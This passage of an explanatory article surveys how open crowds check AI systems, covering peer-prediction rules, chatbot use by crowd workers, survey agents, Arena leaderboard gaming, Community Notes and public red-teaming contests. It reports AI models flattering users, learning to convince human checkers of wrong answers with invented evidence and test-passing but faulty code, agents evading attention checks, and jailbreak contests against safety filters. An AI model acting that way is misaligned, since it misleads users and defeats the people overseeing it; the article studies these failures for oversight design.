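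That condition is the weak point of these rules. In game theory, a situation is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own behavior. Suppose everyone always answers "sound" without reading anything. Under the $1 rule, each person earns $1 every time, and anyone who says "flawed" instead earns nothing. Nobody can gain by switching to honest answers, so this is an equilibrium even though the answers contain no information. Everyone also earns more this way than by being honest, because two honest people who are each right 90% of the time agree only 82% of the time and earn an average of $0.82. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that early peer-prediction rules had the same defect.

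One way to reduce the problem is to pay people only for agreement beyond what would occur anyway. The rule takes how often two people's answers to the same step match and subtracts how often their answers to different steps match. If everyone always says "sound", both rates are 100% and everyone earns nothing. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) describes a rule of this type. It pays people for the correlation between their answers, and they earn the most if everyone tells the truth.

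The average payments per answer in the example would be:

| Payment rule | Everyone is honest | Everyone says "sound" | Everyone follows the same irrelevant clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for a match | $0.82 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $1/f for a match | $1.12 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Matches on the same step minus matches on different steps | $0.025 | $0 | $0.50 |

In the last column, participants agree to say "flawed" whenever a step has, for example, an even number of words, which half of the steps do. They match every time and their answers vary, so even the improved rules pay them more than they pay honest participants. The proofs that honesty earns the most don't cover such tricks, because they assume that people can base their answers only on their own judgment of the question. The subtraction rule also pays little for honest work when flaws are rare, as the bottom row shows. The organizer could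 multiply all the payments by 40, but luck would then cause large swings in earnings.

Other rules also make empty agreement less attractive. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) adjusts an earlier rule for questions with two answers so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) proposes setting everyone's scores to zero when a warning signal detects that they all gave the same answer to every question. In the market described in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), participants take turns making predictions, and everyone except the first earns nothing if the predictions contain no information. Under these rules, honesty pays more than the simplest kinds of empty agreement, but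 everyone giving the same answer can remain an equilibrium.

Real people also may not respond to such rules as the theory predicts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk repeatedly played a very simple peer-prediction game. The researchers explained the general idea and showed the workers what they could earn. The workers answered truthfully less often than people who had no financial reason to be truthful, because the payments encouraged them to coordinate on false answers. An organizer whose volunteers already want to help could therefore get worse answers by adding such a payment rule.

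Mixing in gold questions makes it riskier to agree without checking, because someone who always says "sound" will fail every gold question that contains a flaw. Without gold questions, protection against colluding groups is still weak. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI language models and proves that this method penalizes a model that deceives alone, but the proofs don't cover models that collude.

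## What happens when participants, outsiders or the AI itself game the system?

Majority votes and gold questions work best when participants read the question and try to answer it. Some people will answer carelessly or let an AI answer for them, and one person may open many accounts. Players and developers may chase points that don't reflect useful work, and groups may agree on their answers in advance. Even if every participant is honest, the AI under review may learn what the crowd tends to approve.

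### Careless work and borrowed answers

Careless answers are an old problem and probably still the most common one. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper that judged that less than 3% of its questionnaire responses came from humans and blamed bots for the rest. More recent papers attribute most poor answers to people. Gold questions catch careless answers well.

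Gold questions are less useful against someone who pastes each question into a chatbot, since the chatbot may get them right. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to summarize a medical abstract (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from summaries people wrote for an earlier study. It classified between 33% and 46% of the new summaries as written by a language model, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was small: 46 summaries from 44 workers.

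The following month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to 168 people on the research platform Prolific and again estimated that about a third used a language model (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They then tried to discourage it among another 720 people. Asking workers not to use AI, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, reduced the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 people whose typing times or pasted text indicated that they had used AI, only 11 admitted it. A 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, still puts reported use at nearly one third in crowd work that involves a lot of text.

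The AI-written summaries on Prolific kept 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the others. But they were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for human summaries. This makes them more useful to someone who needs one decent summary but less useful to someone who wants independent votes.

Suppose nine people judge a step in an argument, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If three of them instead ask the same AI model, which is right 90% of the time, those three become better judges, but the majority's accuracy falls to about 96% because the three now make the same mistakes. If five of them ask the AI, the majority always matches the AI's answer and is right 90% of the time.

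The damage falls on the questions that the AI gets wrong:

| People who ask the AI | Majority right overall | Majority right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 98% | 98% |
| 3 of 9 | 96% | 66% |
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 0% |

The last column assumes that people working alone find these questions no harder than others. Participants who consult the AI system they are checking, or a closely related one, will tend to approve the errors that the project recruited them to find.

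The best defense is probably to include some gold questions that experts can answer but popular AI models get wrong. A participant who relies on a chatbot will fail these unusually often. Such questions become harder to find as models improve, and the organizer has to replace them whenever a new model can answer them.

### AI agents that pass as people

An AI agent can also complete a whole task without a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income and education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are simple questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

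Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account alive on a platform that tracks each member's identity, devices and past behavior. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question, but their distinction is sound. Westwood showed what an agent can do, and other researchers have since tried to measure how many agents are taking part.

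Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) studied 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Differences between platforms in how carefully people answered mattered several times more than agents did. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool it used. In a trial, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But Westwood, who declined to join the project, points out that outside researchers can't examine the tool.

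Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, using tests that are published. They first tried the tests on 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed at least one of the five best. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific (not significantly above the in-person rate) to 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. These rates may overstate the share of agents, because people who look things up or paste in text can also fail the tests.

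The expense of running agents has limited the problem so far. One expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Cheaper agents may weaken this barrier. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. Three of them ran on the researchers' own computer, cost nothing but electricity, and passed most checks. Each of the nine failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents' written answers differed from people's much more than their timing or ratings did.

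An oversight project could use that finding by asking participants to explain their verdict in their own words as well as choosing "sound" or "flawed". It could rely much less on the cost of running agents to deter cheating, because a survey cheat wants to profit from each survey, but a company whose product depends on the crowd's verdict might consider $6.23 a vote very cheap.

### Fake accounts and identity checks

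Identity checks make it harder for one person to vote under many names. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company uses bank-grade identity verification and more than 50 checks before people can take part. This is the company's own claim, but Zhang and colleagues separately confirmed that the platforms with low failure rates have enrollment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

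An identity check can't show who wrote an answer, though. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, recruited people through Prolific for a pilot study and recorded what they did on a page with an open-ended question. About 45% tried to copy or paste. That alone doesn't prove they used AI, but one answer included the sentence "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

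Asking for a passport would also put off many people who might otherwise try a game. An organizer could instead make each account earn its vote, as the medical labeling app DiagnosUs does by requiring 25 scored answers first. At half a minute per answer, one person would need about 208 hours to qualify 1,000 accounts. An AI agent that can answer the questions removes most of that work. Someone can also answer honestly for months and lie only on the one item they care about, and checking their identity or past record won't reveal this.

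### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The largest open crowd that judges AI systems votes on a website called Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Anyone can vote, and voters are not paid.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a method that is also common in sports and online games. On the usual scale, if two models have ratings A and B, the chance that voters prefer the first is

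1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. The software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so it can compare two models that were never matched directly if they share opponents. The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, and that a model that beats B will usually beat anything weaker than B.

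Journalists, investors and developers use the ratings to decide which model is best, so developers have a commercial reason to try to raise their own models' scores.

### Publishing only the best score

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million contests and found that Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a competing developer that had complained to Arena about how rarely its model appeared.

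Choosing the highest of many scores gives a developer an advantage even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

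Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the highest score exploits this error. The margins were roughly 20 points either way. If they are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

The two sides also disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replies that Singh and colleagues chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimates that a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink toward zero as new votes came in.

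New votes remove luck, but they don't correct for a version designed to suit the voters' taste. Meta's Llama 4 entry reached second place in Arena's rankings, but the publicly released version later ranked about 32nd. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

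Developers can also use votes to learn that taste. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment didn't measure how people would vote.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit private tests to, for example, three versions at a time. Arena promised smaller changes: it would state openly that any developer may test several versions, and it would mark retired models. If more than ten versions had been tested in parallel, it would also call the released model's score "provisional" until that model had 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 30, 2026, adds that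 the ranking software is public, that a log has recorded changes to the method since July 2025, and that the leaderboard lists only models available to the public. The scores of privately tested versions can therefore still stay hidden. Willison had criticized Arena's first response for not addressing this, because hidden scores encourage developers to keep testing versions until one scores well.

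The StormBound players who earned high scores with useless answers were also gaming the system, though probably unintentionally. In both cases, the best protection is to retest the winners on something they weren't selected for. Arena can collect new votes, and a verification game can check whether a high-scoring answer helps with a proof.

### Votes meant to move the result

Outsiders can also vote dishonestly. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers used an offline copy of Arena to estimate that roughly a thousand votes could promote or demote a chosen model. Arena hides the models' names to prevent this, but the researchers could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. They worked with Arena's developers on defenses such as logins and automated bot tests, which make an attack more expensive but still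 possible.

The top of the leaderboard is easy to change, partly because the leading models are so close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can change the order. It also cites a study by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred manipulated votes, out of 1.7 million, changed the top places.

An oversight project would probably collect far fewer votes on each item. If nine people judge whether a step is sound, a group with five accounts can decide the result if all five can vote on the same step. The simplest defense is to assign items at random. Dishonest accounts would then cast at least five of the nine votes on about one item in 30,000 if they made up 5% of a large crowd, and on about one in ten if they made up 30%.

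Random assignment therefore works well against small groups, especially when identity checks keep them small. It does not protect against a large group with a shared interest, such as a company's customers or employees. Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X, deals with this by requiring agreement among people who usually disagree.

### Paying voters to agree

Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, has used a voting system called UMA to decide what happened. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody objects in time. If someone objects and the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's cryptocurrency tokens vote, with votes weighted by the tokens they have committed. Voters on the winning side gain tokens and the others lose some. Like the simplest peer-prediction rule, this pays people for agreeing, in the hope that the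 truth is the easiest thing to agree on.

In March 2025, Polymarket users traded about $7 million in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The token holders decided that it had, although the two governments did not sign a deal until April 30. The cryptocurrency news site The Block reported accusations that one large holder had used three accounts to cast about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the question, but it refused refunds, saying the market had not failed.

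Some bettors called this an attack by someone who stood to profit from the wrong answer. Others blamed large holders who vote in nearly every dispute and who may have picked the answer they expected to win, because waiting for a clarification would have cost them rewards. The public voting record doesn't establish what the voters intended.

For an oversight project, the second explanation would be more worrying because it requires no conspiracy. A holder with a quarter of the votes needs only a third of the remaining votes to win. Once smaller voters expect that holder to win, the payment rule encourages them to vote the same way, whatever they believe. More accounts or stricter identity checks would not change this, since the system counts tokens and a wealthy voter may use their real name.

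Later in 2025, UMA began allowing only a list of experienced users to propose answers for Polymarket. This should reduce bad proposals, but token holders still decide disputes. An oversight project could avoid the problem more directly by giving each verified person one vote, excluding people with a stake in the result, and paying for accuracy on gold questions instead of agreement with the majority.

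### When the AI learns what people approve

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or making a bad decision. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

On May 2, OpenAI said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, so they probably made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI didn't measure how much of it they caused.

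Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Identity checks and voting limits would not have prevented this, because the ratings came from real people giving honest opinions about their own conversations.

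Training on approval can also make wrong answers harder to recognize. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems.

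The researchers hadn't asked the models to deceive anyone. On the reading task, the trained model selected or invented evidence and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to try, but failed on other inputs. The people in the study worked quickly and the models were from 2024, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But an open crowd would probably also work quickly.

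A developer can cause a milder version of the problem without any training. Suppose a crowd wrongly approves 30% of flawed answers, and a developer whose AI can't answer a question correctly keeps submitting new attempts. If the crowd's mistakes on different attempts are unrelated, the chance that it approves at least one of five flawed answers is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The organizer should therefore count every attempt, for the same reason that Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score.

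The best defense against a model that learns the crowd's taste is to keep some checks out of its training. Experts could examine a random sample of the answers the crowd approved, and developers would use the results only to measure the model, never to train it or choose between versions. If approval rises while accuracy on this sample stays flat, the model is getting better at pleasing people. The check again depends on experts who can recognize the right answer, and it gradually stops working if developers keep adjusting the model until the sample looks good.

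### Does play attract less cheating than pay?

People who play for fun have less reason to hand the game to a chatbot, since that would spoil it. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that this makes games a promising source of human judgments. In their view, paid platforms split work into pieces so small and dull that workers lose interest, then add payments and controls that reduce their interest further. It is then natural for workers to use AI to finish faster.

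The argument draws on psychological research into rewards. In a 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper and colleagues, preschool children who already liked drawing received a promised reward, a surprise reward or no reward. Those promised a reward drew slightly worse pictures and later spent less of their free time drawing.

Larger payments can have the opposite effect. For *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave Israeli students 50 questions from an IQ test and a fixed fee for taking part. Students who received nothing extra for correct answers averaged 28.4 right. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel (about 3 US cents) for each correct answer averaged only 23.1, while those who earned a whole shekel averaged 34.7. Paying volunteers a token amount may therefore be worse than paying them properly or not at all.

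Neither experiment measured cheating, and the verification games give little evidence that players and paid workers differ much. StormBound's designers saw no cheating among unpaid players, but Paradox's paid workers and unpaid players produced about equally good solutions. A leaderboard is also a reward, and people cheat in ordinary online games where they can win only status. Santy and colleagues know of no game that has collected data for machine learning over a long period, so it is unclear whether players would keep enjoying one.

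Unpaid contributors may also turn against a project they think is exploiting them. Santy and colleagues describe how users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free, changed or deleted their posts to stop companies from training AI on them. Volunteers who check a profitable company's AI might feel exploited too.

Removing pay also doesn't remove outsiders' reasons to manipulate the results. Arena doesn't pay its voters, but it still needs defenses against manipulation because its rankings are worth money to developers. StormBound's players behaved well, but no company stood to lose much from a StormBound score, so this is weak evidence about how people would behave in a game whose results could delay a product.

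## Where have open crowds already checked AI systems?

Apart from Arena, where visitors compare AI answers, and Centaur Labs' medical labeling app, few projects have asked an open crowd to check AI systems or prepare data for them. The website Neuronpedia had players explain parts of a language model, and a research team paid workers to write rules for an AI tutor. On X, volunteers decide which AI-written corrections the public sees. Developers have also invited the public to look for failures in their models.

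### Neuronpedia, a game about neurons

A language model contains many simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every word or piece of a word the model reads. Researchers want to know what makes a neuron active because this may help explain the model's behavior. In the summer of 2023, Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, turned this question into a game, starting with one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

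Players saw the pieces of text that activated a neuron most strongly and tried to work out what the texts had in common. They could vote for an existing explanation or write a new one. An AI model then used the new explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each word, and the score depended on how well these predictions matched the real activations. Each score cost about 24 cents, which Lin at first paid himself, so players could submit only three new explanations a day. This limit was later raised to ten. The game eventually had pixel art, a leaderboard and an item shop.

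*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The comparison probably overstates the players' ability, because they could see existing explanations and had most reason to write their own where those looked weak. But as in Foldit, the explanations that scored lower did little harm, since the site could keep whichever scored best.

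Players could also earn more points for a less accurate explanation, because the scoring model often ignored the surrounding words. If a neuron responded to "cat" only after a color, as in "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" could score higher than the correct one. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and no short explanation fits those neurons well.

Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question, and rebuilt the site as a set of tools for researchers. By March 2025 the site held more than 50 million explanations, so the players' 10,000 would have been at most 0.02% of the total. Software must have written nearly all the rest. Lin had hoped to use the players' explanations to train models that could explain neurons.

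Neuronpedia was a game that required no technical knowledge. However, Lin first announced it on forums for people interested in AI safety, and early players needed an account on GitHub, a site for programmers, so they were probably more technical than the general public.

### Rules for an AI tutor

In *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020) studied whether people without AI expertise could specify what an AI system must not do. They began with a small driving game in which 299 paid workers, after three practice levels, judged whether particular moves were safe for a self-driving car. Only 3% to 6% of the workers approved a move that led to a junction with roadblocks in every direction, so most did think ahead. But 40% to 51% approved the move when the trap was one junction further away, which put the danger two decisions ahead.

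The main experiments involved Riddle Books, an online game that teaches children to solve mathematical word problems by drawing diagrams. Its developers wanted an AI system to learn which hints help most, without ever showing a child a misleading one. There were about 100 hints and 540 situations in which a child might ask for help, which made about 54,000 combinations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had to decide which combinations were acceptable.

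In the simplest version, a worker saw one hint and one situation and answered yes or no. Mandel and colleagues mainly measured precision, the share of approved combinations that were acceptable, because a wrong approval could mislead a child while a wrong rejection would only withhold a hint. Precision was 27%, and extra tutorial questions didn't help. When workers had to explain each "yes" but not each "no", about 21 of 26 approvals were correct across two experiments, both of which also used an attention check. Workers also approved far fewer hints this way than when they had to explain both answers.

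Another version let workers write rules that covered many situations at once. They chose phrases from menus to complete a sentence that began "The action applies to". The program then showed them one situation that the rule included and one that it excluded, so they could revise the rule before submitting it. For about $109 each, the two methods gave these results:

| Method | Workers whose answers counted | Combinations approved | Precision |
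|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 26 | 269 | 24% |
| Rules | 7 | 1,246 | 41% |

Multiplying approvals by precision gives roughly 510 acceptable combinations from the rules and 65 from the single cases. But the rules also let through about 735 unacceptable ones, far too many for a system meant to protect children. Workers chose between the two tasks, so the rules task may have attracted people who liked complicated work. One member of the research team judged whether approvals were correct in a sample of about 100 from each method.

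The workers never had to agree. Mandel and colleagues suggest combining their answers by majority vote and blocking any hint that nobody has judged for a situation, but they didn't test this. With only seven people's rules, most combinations of hint and situation might get very few votes.

These participants had no training apart from a short tutorial. The driving test used a game, and the hints were for a game, but the participants wrote the rules as paid work rather than for fun.

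### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes, a much larger project, began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers attach short corrections, usually with a source, to misleading posts on X. Other volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and only notes that pass a test appear to the public. It isn't a game, though contributors earn the right to write notes by rating other people's.

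At first, the notes with the most helpful ratings won. Mohammadi et al. (2026) explain that this was vulnerable to partisanship, because contributors tended to favor notes by people on their own side. X therefore adopted what it calls a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the formula for the rating that person u is expected to give note n:

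μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0. The first number, μ, is the same for everyone, and i_u measures how generously this person usually rates. The numbers f_u and f_n place the person and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The software works out this scale from past ratings, and in practice it roughly follows the political left and right. The last number, i_n, measures the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it. A note appears only if its i_n is at least 0.40, its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several further checks.

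Suppose μ is 0.2, everyone is equally generous (i_u = 0), and raters have a viewpoint of either 0.7 or −0.7. Note A has a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.6. The first group should rate it 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.92 on average, and the second group 0.08. Note B has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0, so both groups should rate it 0.8. If 90 of note A's 100 raters come from the first group, its average rating is about 0.84, higher than note B's, but only note B can appear on X.

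This removes correlated errors that follow a known division between raters. It can't detect a false belief that both groups share, because agreement between the groups raises i_n.

The software also pulls every note's helpfulness toward zero, as if the note had started with about nine ratings of zero. If k people have rated a note, and r is the average amount by which their ratings exceed what generosity and viewpoint would predict, the note needs

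r ≥ 0.40 (1 + 8.97/k).

With 10 ratings, r must be at least 0.76, but with 100 it need only be 0.44. This prevents a few early supporters from getting a note published, but it also delays good notes, which may never get enough ratings. Laprevotte found that 34% of nearly 530,000 unpublished notes that passed the other main checks would also pass this one if they received enough further ratings like those they already had.

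### Few notes, and late ones

X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that contributors proposed between November 2025 and August 2026, or about 11%. Published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, according to research that Laprevotte cites. Older studies found that about 80% of a post's engagement had usually happened by then. Professional fact-checkers can be slower. During the 2022 US midterm elections, their checks came a median of four days after a false story first appeared.

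Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is stronger on eight measures than the support for at least five notes that X published earlier. On past data, adding this rule to the current system would have published 39% more notes. When both methods published a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the current system, but only 5.6% under the new rule. However, five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published under the new rule, up from 4.0%.

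People try to influence the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers that asked members to rate a public note as unhelpful. The note lost its public status about a day later. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals from this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove the appeal caused the change, but a system that depends on volunteers' ratings is clearly a target for organized groups.

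### AI takes over much of the writing

Automated accounts were active before X formally invited them. Fortune (2025) reported that the most prolific English-language contributor was a bot-like account that flagged cryptocurrency scams. It had submitted more than 43,000 notes by March 2025, and 3.1% of them went live.

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes. For example, at least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an automated abuse check. After that, its daily limit depends on how people rate its notes, as measured by its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that reach the public minus the share that raters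 reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a hit rate of 20% allows 500. Raters can see that an AI wrote the note.

AI writers' share of published Community Notes grew quickly. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that one AI account had published 1,143 notes between September 1 and mid-November, more than any other contributor. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, AI writers supplied about 11% of published notes in December and 18% in early January. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of published notes.

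The biggest AI writer on Community Notes now belongs to the team that runs the program. Miller and colleagues, who are on that team, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones while using 22% of the raters' effort. It saves ratings by choosing posts that are likely to need a note, discarding weak drafts, and deleting notes that do badly after as few as three ratings. The number of notes published per day rose 86% from the start of September 2025 to late September 2026.

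AI and human writers mostly covered different posts. Among posts with a published note in June, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a type of note X introduced in February 2026, which its AI model Grok drafts and contributors then improve through ratings and suggestions.

Indicator objects that a project meant to broaden the range of voices is now in the hands of "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". It also found signs that people were losing interest. Of those who wrote their first note in January 2024, 67% wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of a later group. Research that Laprevotte cites suggests one reason, which is that most notes are never published, and people whose first note is published are far more likely to write again.

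Keith Coleman, who leads the project at X, replied to Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", pointing out that more and more of them pass the ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's study of data from September 2025 to March 2026, also found little sign that AI was driving people away. Human contributors kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while the AI writers' output grew. The data end before AI accounts wrote half of the published notes, so they don't show what happened afterwards.

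### Are the AI notes accurate?

Raters preferred AI notes to human notes in most comparisons. R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes were published, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a final verdict, raters accepted 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes. But quality depended on the developer. Two of the 24 active AI accounts did much worse than the human average, with 31.6% and 46.2% of their verdicts favorable.

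*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) gives the most careful comparison of AI and human notes. From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer, which submitted 1,614 notes, and compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI notes were published less often, 13.1% of the time compared with 18.0% for human notes. They also tended to arrive later, because AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

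Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings. People near the political center rated AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than human notes. Left-leaning people favored AI notes by a similar margin, but right-leaning people rated the two kinds almost equally. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were tied 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons, a real but small lead.

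Raters, who could also give reasons, credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes and called them biased less often. But in 36.6% of the critical ratings of AI notes, raters said the note wasn't needed, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. The figure for human notes was 25.7%. Raters called the note incorrect in 24.0% of critical ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, which is not a clear difference. The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from tone and sourcing.

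A helpful rating also doesn't prove that a note is true. The best-known accuracy check, a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, found that about 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers. Li and Bakker measured raters' opinions and the reputation of the websites the notes cited, and Miller and colleagues measured ratings and publication. Neither team had experts check whether the notes were correct.

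That gap matters more now that developers train AI writers on the crowd's past ratings. Miller and colleagues' writer combines a version of Grok trained on data about which notes people found helpful with a model that predicts whether a draft will pass. Like OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o, this could reinforce faults that raters regularly miss.

### Public contests to find failures

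Failure-finding contests look most like games. A participant tries to make a model break its developer's rules, and judges or software check whether it did. One of the largest took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. By the organizers' count, about 2,200 people, including community college students, held more than 17,000 conversations with eight companies' models. Judges accepted roughly 15% of the conversations as failures. The participants had no special training in AI, but many people at a hacker conference already enjoy looking for faults.

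Harder contests depend on very few people. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to test a system that blocks questions about chemical weapons. It reported that 339 people took part and four got through all eight levels, and it paid those four $55,000 in total. The company used a later version of the system to protect Claude Opus 4, released that May. In the spring of 2025 the security company Gray Swan held a contest in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and the organizers turned some of the most effective ones into a test for future models.

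Success rates in the three events aren't comparable, because the tasks and models differed and many reports may describe the same weakness. Developers can still use even one confirmed failure, whoever found it.

### What each crowd could settle

| Project | Task | Feedback | Who did most of the work | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Explain what activates a neuron | Automatic score | Not reported | Public explanations, then the game closed |
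| Rules for an AI tutor | Decide where each hint is acceptable | Example situations, but no score for correctness | Seven workers wrote all the rules that counted | Research experiment |
| Community Notes | Write and rate short corrections | Publication, often hours later | Eight AI accounts wrote half the published notes in May 2026, and many thousands of people rate them | X shows accepted notes to everyone |
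| Failure-finding contests | Make a model break its rules | Confirmation by judges or software | In Anthropic's contest, four of 339 people passed every level | Stronger protections and new tests |

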